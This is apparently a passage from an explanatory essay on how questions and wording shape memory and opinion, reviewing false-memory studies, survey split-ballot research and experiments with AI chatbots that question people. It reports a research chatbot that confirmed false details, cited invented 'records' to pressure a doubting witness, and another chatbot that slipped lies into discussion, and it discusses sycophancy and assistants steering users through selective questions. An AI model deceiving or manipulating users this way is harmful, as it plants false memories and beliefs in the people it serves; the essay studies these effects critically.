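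However, warning people after they had met misinformation reduced its effect by nearly half, according to a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay. *The history of an idea*, a review of fifty years of research by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), cites this result. Warnings had no effect in some studies and removed the misinformation effect completely in others. Warnings that identify the false detail work better than general ones. A warning cannot bring back a memory that no longer exists, so where warnings work, people must still have had the original memory or must have been relying on the false detail for some other reason. Different people in the same experiment probably make the same mistake for different reasons.

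The review also describes an experiment in which Karen Mitchell and Zaragoza showed people a film of a burglary and then asked them questions that included false details either once or three times. People were more likely to accept a false detail when it appeared three times. As the calculation about the robbers' car showed, repetition by the same asker should add little evidence, so this result is hard to explain as sensible reasoning from the question. People also accept misinformation more readily once their memory of the event has faded, so an assistant can mislead someone more easily about a meeting last spring than about one this morning.

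Some famous experiments led people to remember events that never happened, but they used false assertions, not just questions. In the "lost in the mall" study, researchers worked with participants' relatives to write a false story about the participant getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, then presented it as something that really happened. After a few interviews, about a quarter of participants remembered all or part of it. In the experiments with questions, people added or changed details of an event they had witnessed.

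### Which results have held up

The effect of the verb on speed estimates has replicated poorly. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, showed 1,204 people a nine-second video of a crash. They compared "smashed" with "hit" and, in their last experiment, with the milder "contacted". Neither comparison produced an overall difference in speed estimates. When participants imagined another accident, they thought "smashed" implied about 61 miles per hour and "hit" about 45, but they didn't apply this difference to the crash they had watched.

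Holmes and colleagues list earlier studies from 1978, 1988 and 2021 that failed to find the effect, and others that found it only in certain settings or age groups. In their own experiments, people who wrote longer descriptions of the crash before estimating its speed were less likely to give estimates that matched the verb, perhaps because they had a firmer memory of the crash. This could explain the mixed results. The analysis was exploratory, though the pattern appeared in both of the paper's main experiments. The study used only one clip, and people took part online, which may have made the estimates more variable and a small effect harder to detect.

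They did not retest the broken glass. A large replication of the original study in about 20 languages is in preparation, and in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan describes an awkward discovery made during that work. Loftus recalled in an interview that although the students saw no broken glass, they may have heard glass breaking. If so, a student who reported broken glass had some basis for it in the film. But the sound would not explain the difference between the groups, since they all watched the same film. The soundtrack and the suggestive verb may both have contributed, which is a more complicated finding than the one in most textbooks.

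The effect of a single loaded verb is therefore weak evidence that questions can steer beliefs. There is stronger evidence for the effect of false presuppositions about particular objects, some of it from a chatbot experiment done nearly fifty years after the barn experiment.

### A chatbot questions the witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a supermarket. Participants then played Pac-Man for about as long. The researchers had told them only that the study was about how people view video coverage of a crime, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

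The control group had no interview. A second group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions. A third group answered the same questions from what they believed was an AI police chatbot, which followed a script and went on to the next question after each answer. The fourth group also thought they were talking to a police chatbot, but theirs used GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models available, to comment on their answers.

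Five of the 25 questions contained false details. They implied that the robbers had come by car and had a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. One of the questions was "Did the male customer resist when the robber brandished a knife?" Answering either "yes" or "no" means accepting that the robber had a knife. After another short break, everybody answered 25 new questions on a seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes", and the researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side for a false detail as a false memory. They repeated this test a week later with the 194 people who came back.

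| Group | False memories straight away | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of answers to the five critical test questions. People who talked to the generative chatbot immediately accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, which is 36.4%. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe this figure as the percentage of users who were misled, but the averages don't show how many people accepted at least one false detail.

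On the first test, all three kinds of questioning produced significantly more false memories than the control condition. The generative chatbot produced significantly more than either the form or the scripted chatbot, which did not differ significantly from each other.

### The chatbot that agreed

The generative chatbot made assertions as well as asking questions. It was instructed to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answer was in line with the evidence, and often to add further details. One user agreed that there was a security camera where the robbers had left their car, although there was no car. The chatbot called the answer correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the user's attention to detail.

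The chatbot also pressured people who objected. One participant, asked about the robber with the tattoo, wasn't sure that any robber had one. The chatbot responded with invented evidence, saying that this answer did not match "the records we have" and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant had been right to question the premise, but later reported having seen the tattoo.

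The scripted chatbot therefore tests the strict case, since it asked questions and didn't comment on the answers. It raised false memories from 10.8% to 26.8%, an increase of 16 percentage points. The generative chatbot raised them by 25.6 points, so questions alone produced a little over three-fifths of the larger effect. The remaining 9.6 points came from the generative chatbot's comments, which confirmed false details, elaborated on them and repeated them. Earlier research with human interviewers also found that confirming a witness's false answer strengthens the false memory. The experiment can't separate the effects of confirmation and repetition, because the chatbot's comments did both.

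Chan and colleagues connect the result to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they already seem to believe. But the researchers had instructed this chatbot to agree with false answers and to dispute some true ones. The experiment shows how such replies can affect memory, and provides little evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would give them.

Putting the questions in a chat window had no clear effect. The scripted chatbot produced slightly more false memories than the form, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the plausible difference between 3 points fewer and 14 points more. Fifty people per group is too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the chatbot. The chatbot asked 25 fixed questions in order, without adapting them to the answers, so its results cannot show whether an AI that adapts its questions would be more persuasive.

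The effect of the false details is a little harder to isolate here because the control group answered no questions before the first test, whereas Loftus's control group in the baby carriage experiment answered 40 harmless ones. Some of the 16-point difference could come from the interview itself, which took time and gave people more to confuse with the video. A control group that answered 25 accurate questions would have shown how much.

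People in all three questioned groups also scored higher than the control group on confidence in their false memories. Each false memory scored between one and three, but the control group averaged 0.475 and the scripted chatbot group 0.811, which is possible only if the averages include zeros for answers that weren't false memories. A higher score may therefore mean that people had more false memories, that they felt surer of them, or both. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups.

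The researchers also looked for people who were especially easy to mislead. Participants with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, as did those with more experience of AI in general and those more interested in crime investigations. The first two results seem inconsistent, and the analysis tested 17 characteristics at once, so these findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. How trustworthy people found the AI did not significantly predict their errors. Neither did age, gender or education, the characteristics the researchers had named in advance.

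Wider research has found no easy way to identify the people at risk. Loftus and colleagues report that young children and older adults tend to be more susceptible, but that people with exceptionally accurate memories of their own lives accept misinformation as often as anyone else. They also note that people more readily form false memories that fit what they already believe. This suggests that it would be easier for an assistant to plant a false, unflattering detail about a politician in the memory of someone who already dislikes that politician.

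### A week later

After a week, the false-memory rate was 28.4% in the scripted chatbot group and 20.4% in the control group. The difference had fallen from 16 points to 8 and was no longer statistically significant. It narrowed because the control group's rate rose, while the scripted chatbot group's rate barely changed. Only the generative chatbot group still differed significantly from the control group.

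The test itself may explain this. It asked everyone questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", which was the first the control group had heard of a car. A week later, some of them may have remembered the car and forgotten that it came from a test. In Loftus's baby carriage experiment, the rate after a week was 8.4% in the control group, which had no earlier test, and 15.6% in the group asked direct questions of this kind, although the difference was not significant. Her control group's rate was also far below the 20.4% in Chan and colleagues' study. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different films and answer scales, and ordinary forgetting could also have led people to guess "yes" more often.

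If the test did contaminate the control group, the 8-point difference understates the questions' lasting effect. The sample is also too small to show whether the effect lasts. The same rough calculation puts the scripted chatbot's effect after a week anywhere from about zero to 17 points, so it could have disappeared or remained as large as on the first day. A researcher could check for contamination by testing half of each group only after the week was over.

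### False statements in a conversation

Several of the same researchers later tested a chatbot that lied outright, slipping false information into its discussion of an article (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025, *Slip Through the Chat*). After 180 people read the article, some read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the study tested only immediate recall and that the article had no particular personal relevance to participants.

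In this experiment, as in the one with the generative police chatbot, the AI presented false claims as true. In both, conversation misled people more than a written text or form did. The scripted chatbot, which only asked questions, was not clearly more misleading than a form. One possible reason is that an AI can adapt false statements to what the person has just said, but can't adapt scripted questions in this way.

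A chatbot can also respond to a participant's answers using only questions. When the participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, for example, a chatbot could have asked, "Which arm might it have been on?" That would have repeated the false detail without asserting it. The effect of such a question was not tested with either the scripted chatbot or the generative one.

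## Question wording in surveys: changed answers and changed beliefs

Survey researchers have long known that question wording can affect the opinions people report. They test this mainly with the split ballot, in which random halves of a sample answer different versions of the same question. If the halves differ by more than chance would explain, the wording changed the answers, but it may not have changed what anyone thinks.

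### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment in which some respondents were asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% of Americans would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the two figures should match. The gap suggests that at least a fifth of Americans would have said no to both questions.

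The result has held up well. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that found the same effect in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages. But it doesn't appear with every topic. In a 1989 American survey, 34% said they would forbid a speech by an admitted communist, and 35% said they would not allow one.

Rugg's gap can appear without anyone changing their mind. "Forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can sound like approval, so a person who is mildly uneasy about a speech may reject both. The experiments described in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* support this explanation, since they indicate that people with similar attitudes answer differently depending on the verb. If an assistant asked Marta whether the council should forbid cars on the high street, and later whether it should allow them, she could say no both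 times without changing her opinion.

### Welfare and the poor

The largest well-documented wording effect comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Rasinski (1988) analysed split ballots from three years of the survey. In 1985, 65.2% of people asked about "assistance to the poor" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 19.8% of those asked about "welfare".

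*Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) followed eleven pairs of wordings through 15 surveys and about 29,300 interviews. The table gives the six largest average gaps in the percentage of people who answered "too little".

| Wording with more support | Wording with less support | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | Welfare | 43.7 |
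| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | 6.4 |
| Education | Improving the nation's education system | 4.0 |

The other five gaps were no larger than 1.3 points, so the welfare result is famous partly because it is unusual. The gap persisted in 2018, when the figures were 73.2% for the poor and 23.6% for welfare (Smith and Son, 2019, *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*).

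The wording "halting the rising crime rate" makes the question loaded because it presupposes that crime is rising, which Smith notes was often untrue. Its advantage over "law enforcement" shrank after 1994, as crime fell. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed the false premise, but says there is no easy way to test this. The wordings also differ in that one refers to a result and the other to an activity, so we can't attribute all 10 points to the presupposition.

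Researchers used to assume that question wording changed answers by persuading people, mostly those with little education or unstable views. Rasinski's figures fit that assumption poorly. In 1984, 51.0% of people who had been to college wanted to spend more on solving the problems of big cities, while 17.9% wanted to spend more on assistance to big cities, a gap of 33 points. Among people who had not finished high school, the gap was 19 points. Rasinski concludes that the wording mostly changes what people think the question is about and what it brings to mind. "Welfare" may suggest wasteful programmes and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" suggests people in need. He acknowledges that researchers had yet to show this directly.

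Someone can also sincerely answer the two wordings differently, because "welfare" refers to particular programmes and "assistance to the poor" could mean almost any kind of help. If an assistant switched from one phrase to the other halfway through a conversation, it could record a large change of opinion even though the person hadn't changed their mind.

### Order and agreement

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one even when the wording of both stays the same. In a 1948 survey, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States when they hadn't first been asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Among those who had, the figure was 73%. Most people wanted Russia to admit American reporters, and it then seemed unfair to refuse communist reporters the same treatment.

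This effect has replicated less consistently than Rugg's. In 36 later attempts, mostly with American samples, researchers found a significant effect in the expected direction only 36% of the time. When they combined all the samples, the effect was clear, and the samples did not differ more than chance would explain. A real effect much smaller than the original 36 points would produce this pattern. Order effects in general are common enough to worry pollsters. In *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys*, Tourangeau, Singer and Presser (2003) varied the order of questions about privacy in two surveys. In four of their five experiments, the order changed the answers in both surveys.

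People also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10%. To measure it, researchers can show half of a sample a claim such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and the other half its negation. If more people accept the claim than reject its negation, some people are agreeing regardless of what the statement says.

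*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* applies this method to political rumours and finds that the result depends heavily on who is answering. The gap was 14.7 points in data from 2020 and 11.7 points in a repeat of the survey on the same online platform in August 2025. On a panel with more reliable respondents, it was only 4.9 points. These respondents also gave much the same answers to either version of a widely publicised claim about pets being eaten in Springfield, Ohio. Much of the acquiescence in such surveys therefore probably comes from careless or fraudulent answers rather than from a general readiness to believe whatever a question suggests.

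### Building an answer from what comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, set out to explain both wording effects and why people answer the same question differently at different times. When interviewers put the same questions to the same Americans in January and June 1980, only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have matched by chance. On relations with Russia, 13% switched between wanting more cooperation and wanting a tougher line.

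Zaller and Feldman propose that most people hold reasons on both sides of most issues. When asked a question, people recall a few of these reasons, particularly any that the question or recent events have made prominent, and answer on that basis. Zaller and Feldman describe a man from an earlier study by Jennifer Hochschild who couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but "welfare cheats" made him angry. He might give one answer to a question about the poor and another to a question about welfare. Some earlier researchers had instead concluded that many people have no real opinions and choose almost at random, while others thought that people have stable opinions which vague questions measure badly.

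A toy calculation shows how a person's answers could change while her beliefs stay the same. Suppose Marta has four reasons for closing the high street to cars and six against. Each time somebody asks, she recalls three of the ten at random and answers with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 40 contain at least two reasons for closure, so she will support it a third of the time. If somebody asks her twice, there is a 56% chance that she will give the same answer both times.

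Now suppose the assistant first asks about December's traffic, so that one of the three is certain to be a reason for closure. She needs only one more from the other two, which gives her a 58% chance of supporting the closure. The question has raised that chance by 25 percentage points without giving her a new reason. If a friend asks her a neutral question next week, when the traffic is no longer on her mind, the chance is back to a third.

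The calculation also shows that people whose reasons nearly all point one way would be hard to move. If nine of Marta's ten reasons were against closure, reminding her of the tenth could never produce a majority in favour. Real surveys show a similar pattern. *Carryover effects in attitude surveys* reports on 1,174 people who answered either related or unrelated questions before the main one. The related questions had more effect on people whose beliefs about the issue were both mixed and important to them, and who therefore had plenty of reasons that a question could bring to mind.

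A word may likewise have no effect on people who attach little value to what it refers to. In a 1974 experiment, 65.8% of Americans said they would let a person make a speech against religion, and 71.7% said they would when the question asked about allowing the person "the freedom" to make it. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The extra words increased support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. The researchers attribute the difference to freedom being a more prominent value in those five countries. An assistant that knew a user's values could choose its words accordingly, which isn't possible in a printed survey.

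Some wording effects don't work through memory. *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement* divides answering into four steps: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement and selecting a response. The word "welfare" probably affects interpretation and retrieval, while "forbid" seems to affect mainly the selection of a response.

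If a question works by bringing reasons to mind, its effect should depend on how recently the person heard it. *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* describes a telephone survey on four issues that tested this. For example, before a question about policy toward Nicaragua, some people answered questions about the Vietnam War and others about Cuba. The earlier questions changed the answers on three of the four issues, and had the most effect when asked in a block immediately before the main question. An effect that weakens within one phone call may not last until the person is next asked a neutral question, let alone until an election. The spending experiments cannot show how long such effects last, because each person heard one version of the question and answered it once.

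### When an answer becomes a belief

A conversation could have a more lasting effect if it gave Marta a new reason. Suppose she comes away believing that trade rose in other towns, and now has five reasons for closure and six against. Her chance of supporting it under a neutral question rises from 33% to 42%. That is a smaller change than the traffic question produced immediately, but it will last as long as she remembers the claim. On this model, loaded questions are more likely than selective ones to change beliefs permanently. Selective questions are the hardest kind of steering to remove from an assistant, but their effects may fade sooner.

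The effects of question wording may not fade if the person feels bound by an earlier answer. People who had just said that Russia should admit American reporters found it awkward to keep Russian ones out. Marta has told the assistant that she will probably support the closure, and she might say so again to a neighbour to avoid seeming fickle. If she then had to defend her position, she would look for more reasons. The reporters experiment shows only that one answer can influence another in the same interview, not that the pressure lasts for weeks.

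There is better evidence that questions can affect what people do later. Asking people whether they intend or expect to do something makes them somewhat more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood et al., 2016) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If the behaviour followed a bell curve, a typical person who had answered the question would do more of it than about 59% of people who hadn't. The analysis found little support for the explanations it tested, including that the question makes attitudes easier to recall.

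Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) reviewed trials of health behaviour in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* and again found a small effect, but the results varied for reasons they couldn't explain. They also found signs of publication bias, where trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the true effect may be smaller. Behaviour can also change without a change in belief. Someone who exercises more after being asked about exercise probably already thought it was a good idea.

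Push polls are a cruder attempt to persuade through questions. A campaign phones voters, pretending to conduct a survey, and asks something like, "Would you be less likely to support the mayor if you knew she had hidden a safety report?" The wording "if you knew" presupposes the hidden report without stating that it exists. The caller asks how voters would react to the accusation, not whether they believe it, so their answers are not evidence that the call worked. To find out, a researcher would have to choose at random which voters to call, then later ask both those who were called and those who weren't about the mayor in a separate survey. Without that comparison, a candidate's defeat after a push poll is weak evidence that the poll contributed to it.

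### Interviewers that write their own questions

A printed survey with biased wording at least has the same bias for everyone. The General Social Survey kept its standard wordings for decades so that answers could be compared over time. An AI interviewer that writes its own follow-up questions loses this consistency. If it borrows each person's vocabulary, as a considerate interviewer might, it could ask one person about "welfare" and another about "the poor". Two groups with identical opinions could then appear to differ by more than 40 points.

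AI interviewers seem dependable when they have a script. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI systems that conduct interviews by voice, covers three studies and finds no report of an interviewer inventing questions or asking them out of order. According to the review, some research suggests that follow-up questions the AI writes itself draw out fuller answers, but their quality is unclear. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kaiyrbekov and colleagues in which people skipped fewer questions with AI phone agents than on web forms, but the agents carried a higher risk of distorting answers with leading questions. An interviewer that is good at getting reluctant people to answer may be recording some opinions they don't hold.

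One less worrying result comes from *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), in which a chatbot's requests to confirm an answer barely changed how many people fell into each response category. But those requests were meant to improve the data, not slant it, and stable totals could hide people changing their answers in opposite directions.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested follow-up questions like those an assistant such as Marta's would ask. An AI asked each of 46 adults ten open questions, then three to five more that quoted their own words and pursued anything unclear, inconsistent or emotional. The participants then decided what they would do in 25 dilemmas, and another AI tried to predict their decisions from the transcripts. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the predictions were right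 about 40% of the time with the tailored questions and 39% with the fixed ones. Across the whole sample, guessing the most popular answer did just as well as the AI.

The study was about prediction, but its interview could easily have influenced the result. The researchers asked the fixed questions after the dilemmas so that they could not affect the decisions. But everyone answered the tailored questions before the dilemmas, so there was no comparison group to show what people would have chosen without an interview. The poor predictions are also a reason to be cautious about interview transcripts, because what people say about themselves over an hour may reveal little about how they will decide a particular case.

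None of these studies measures whether an AI's questions changed anyone's beliefs beyond the interview. Developers couldn't settle this just by having language models play the respondents. Braun put differently worded questions to five models and found that in English they leaned toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. People lean toward agreement, so a test on simulated respondents could miss the bias it was meant to detect. Braun's models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but developers would need to compare them with people before relying on them.

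### Measuring a change of belief

To show that an AI's questions changed a belief, a researcher should ask about it in neutral words before and after the conversation, include a control group, and ask again after a delay. The before-and-after questions should come from a separate survey, not the AI, so that the AI's phrasing doesn't carry over. Since no wording is perfectly neutral, a random half of each group could be asked whether a council should close a street to cars, and the other half whether it should keep the street open to them. A change that appears under only one version is probably a change in answers rather than in beliefs.

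The control group should talk to the same AI for the same length of time about an unrelated topic. Suppose 40% of each group supports a street closure at the start. Right after the conversations, support is 55% in the group that the AI questioned about the closure and 43% in the control group. Support rose 15 points in the first group and 3 in the second, so the questions added 12 points. If support a month later is 46% in the questioned group and 44% in the control group, only 2 of those 12 points have lasted.

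Taking the early surveys could change how participants answer the final one, as the first memory test may have done in the robbery experiment, so some participants should take only the final survey. If the gap between the questioned group and the control group is the same among these participants, the early surveys did not create it.

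## Socratic questioning and the reasons people give themselves

The assistant's first question to Marta, probably its fairest, was why she thought most customers drive to the high street. The question gave her no facts about traffic and didn't hint at an answer. It still made her less sure of her view, because she looked for a reason and realised she was guessing.

If she had found several, she might have become more sure. Psychologists have observed both outcomes, and which one occurs seems to depend partly on what the question asks for and partly on how much the person already knows. Chatbot experiments have mostly found that questioning softens people's views, which doesn't always make those views more accurate.

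### Reasons of one's own

Self-persuasion is belief change caused by reasons that people produce themselves. In a 1954 experiment, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King gave students the outline of an argument and had them take turns presenting it while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the position than the listeners did. In a follow-up two years later, students who improvised a talk changed their opinions more than students who read a script aloud, so making up the arguments seemed to matter more than saying them aloud.

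People may find their own reasons persuasive because they choose ones that fit their experience and have no other speaker's motives to suspect. Counsellors rely on this in motivational interviewing, which Li and colleagues count among the forerunners of their AI Reflector, by asking questions that lead clients to voice their own reasons for changing. If a counsellor asks a heavy drinker what would be better about drinking less, the drinker will probably list some benefits. Asking what the drinker enjoys about alcohol would produce a different list.

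An assistant could ask Marta what she would enjoy about a street without cars. The reasons she gave would be her own, and they might all be true, but the assistant would have chosen which side she argued. The effect could also outlast that of the question about December's traffic, because people who improvise an answer sometimes think of a reason that is new to them.

### When thinking hardens a view

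In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that thinking about something for a few minutes can make an opinion more extreme. In one experiment, people listened to a recording of a partner who was either likeable or unpleasant. Some then thought about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Although they received no new information, those who had time to think rated the likeable partner more favourably and the unpleasant one less favourably than the distracted group did.

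Knowledge appears to strengthen the effect. Tesser and Christopher Leone had men and women think about football tackles and women's fashions. Thinking made the men's opinions more extreme mainly about the tackles, and the women's mainly about the fashions. Tesser proposed that people who know a subject already have a set of ideas about it, so they can produce thoughts that fit their first impression and explain away those that don't.

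Li and colleagues connect this danger to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. Opponents in an argument point out weak reasons, but a person thinking alone tends to collect support for what they already believe.

An AI's questions could take the opponent's place, but an assistant that kept asking "What else makes you think so?" could make the problem worse by helping the user build a one-sided case. To prevent this, the AI Reflector is instructed not to keep asking for reasons on the same side once the user has given a clear one.

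### Explaining how instead of why

Questions about how something works often make people less confident that they understand it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because many found that they couldn't fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits, perhaps because people mistake being able to picture a device's parts for knowing how they work together.

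Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the idea to politics in 2013. They asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards, participants rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their position instead of explaining the policy did not become more moderate. This seemed to suggest that questioners should ask how a policy works rather than why someone supports it.

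The political half of the result has not replicated well. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three close, preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants. They again found that people reported understanding a policy less well after explaining it, but these people's positions did not become significantly more moderate. People who listed reasons for their position tended to become more extreme, which is consistent with Tesser's work.

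This makes sense if people's positions don't depend on knowing how a policy works. Someone may support a flat tax because it seems fair, or because a party they trust supports it, and they can hold either reason without being able to explain the details. Marta's guess about drivers was different because her whole case against the closure depended on it.

The written prompts in Li and colleagues' experiment had a similar result. Participants who answered them rated their understanding of the policy 0.20 standard deviations lower than participants who had watched an unrelated video, but their positions were 0.14 standard deviations more extreme. The difference in extremity came from an exploratory analysis and only just reached significance. The prompts did not ask for a step-by-step explanation, so this was not a direct test of Fernbach's claim, but it does show that people can feel less knowledgeable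 without becoming more moderate.

### A conversation with Chip

Street epistemology had only anecdotal support before *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, because long conversations with many believers cost too much. In April 2024, Meyer and colleagues surveyed 2,036 Americans, using quotas to match the population on age, sex, race, income and education. Participants rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10.

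Three-quarters of the participants were in the conspiracy part of the study. For each of them, the researchers chose a theory the person had rated 6 or higher, as close to 8 as possible, and randomly assigned one of three tasks: listing reasons for believing the theory, listing reservations about it, or discussing it with Chip, which typically took five minutes. The remaining quarter listed their reservations about a statement on food that they agreed with, such as that spicy food is good for metabolism. Everyone then immediately rated their statement again.

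The survey's introduction told participants that Chip would "only ask questions, and will not state facts or its own opinions" (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024, *Respondent instructions/prompts for each condition*). This was not quite accurate, since Chip also offered interpretations and a summary. Participants therefore had reason to think they were getting only questions when they were not.

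Meyer and colleagues gave Chip an eleven-step plan. Chip was to ask for a nickname, clarify what the belief meant, and then ask whether it was important to the person and how they had come to hold it. Next it was to ask about their reservations, how they would view contrary evidence, and whether the belief had led to any important choices. In between, it was to gently challenge their assumptions.

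A sample conversation published by Meyer and colleagues shows how little examination this could involve. The participant believed that the Food and Drug Administration was keeping natural cancer cures from the public under pressure from drug companies. When Chip asked how they had come to believe this, they replied that the world was in a bad state and not improving. When it asked for evidence, they talked about how unsafe cities were. They never gave a reason for thinking that anyone was hiding cures. They later told Chip that the problem was "more of government than FDA". Chip acknowledged the correction, but its summary again described the belief as being about the FDA, and the participant said they were satisfied with it.

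### Did the questions change anything?

Agreement fell significantly in all four groups, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly between any two groups. *Regression results from Figure 1* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) compares the three conspiracy groups with the food group in an analysis of 1,236 people, adjusting for age, education, sex and race. The table shows how much more agreement fell in each conspiracy group than in the food group, in points on the 0-to-10 scale, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

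| Task | Extra fall compared with food group | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| List reasons for the theory | 0.03 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| List reservations about the theory | 0.30 | −0.02 to 0.61 |
| Talk to Chip | 0.06 | −0.26 to 0.37 |

Chip therefore did about as well as asking people to list their reasons, and 0.24 points worse than asking them to list their reservations. That difference is small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, since the standard errors imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) got much the same results in *Replication of analyses retaining subjects who failed attention checks*, when they required people to pass at least three of the six checks instead of all six.

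The declines did not occur in every group. Meyer and colleagues found no significant change among people who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. The researchers suspect that the question really measured how confident people were that they were right. That could explain the odd result, since people who care about accuracy should be the most willing to correct a mistake. Reflection also had no significant effect on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, and may even have strengthened some of their beliefs. In the model of survey answers described earlier, these people's reasons nearly all point the same way, so asking for more reasons would not be expected to weaken their views.

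All four groups in the study did a reflection task, and no group simply rated the same statement twice. Ratings could therefore have fallen because of the reflection, because people were answering the same question again, or because people chosen for high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time. Listing reasons for a belief strengthened it in Crawford and Ruscio's replications, but here ratings fell afterward. That difference would be less surprising if part of the fall in every group had nothing to do with the task. The comparisons between tasks are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them.

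Another problem with the reservations task is that it presupposes people have reservations. It told them to "list the factors that contribute to your reservations" and to state precisely which reservations were "preventing you from fully endorsing" the theory. Someone who rated a theory 8 out of 10 may have some, but some people just avoid the ends of a scale. The article also gives the eligible ratings as 6 to 9 in one place and 6 to 10 in another, and someone who answered 10 would have had nothing to list.

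People in this position might invent a reservation to complete the task, then lower their rating to avoid contradicting what they had just written. In the Epstein conversation, Chip instead asked, "Are there any doubts or reservations you have regarding this belief?", which a person can easily answer with no. The prompt with the largest fall in ratings was therefore also the most loaded, and the experiment can't separate the effect of reflecting on doubts from the effect of a prompt that assumes they exist. Telling half the group that they could write "none" would have helped separate the two.

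### A comparison with a video

Li and colleagues included the kind of control group the Chip study lacked. Some participants talked to the AI Reflector or answered written prompts, while others watched a seven-minute video unrelated to the policy. The table shows how many people changed their position between the first survey and the survey after this stage.

| Activity | Changed their rating | Switched between for, neutral and against |
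|---|---|---|
| Talked to the AI | 30.1% | 13.8% |
| Answered written prompts | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| Watched the video | 17.4% | 6.4% |

Of the people who watched the video, 17.4% changed their rating although nobody had asked them to reflect. Without this group, the researchers might have credited the AI with all of the 30.1% who changed their rating after using it. Subtracting the video group's share leaves an effect of nearly 13 percentage points. On the seven-point scale, ratings moved an average of 0.42 points, up or down, with the AI, 0.30 with the written prompts and 0.24 with the video.

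The AI Reflector's advantage over the written prompts is more informative than Chip's lack of an advantage over its own written prompts. The AI Reflector and its prompts covered the same topics, but the AI could also make statements, so its advantage might have come from those and not from better questions.

By the end of the group discussion, people in all three conditions had moved by similar amounts, between 0.73 and 0.79 points. Those who talked to the AI seem to have done some of their reconsidering before the discussion, while the others did theirs during it. Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer anyone, and they found no difference between conditions in the overall direction of change. This is reassuring, but both comparisons use opinions recorded after people had talked to two others, and that discussion could have hidden an earlier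 push from the AI.

### Moderating people with extreme views

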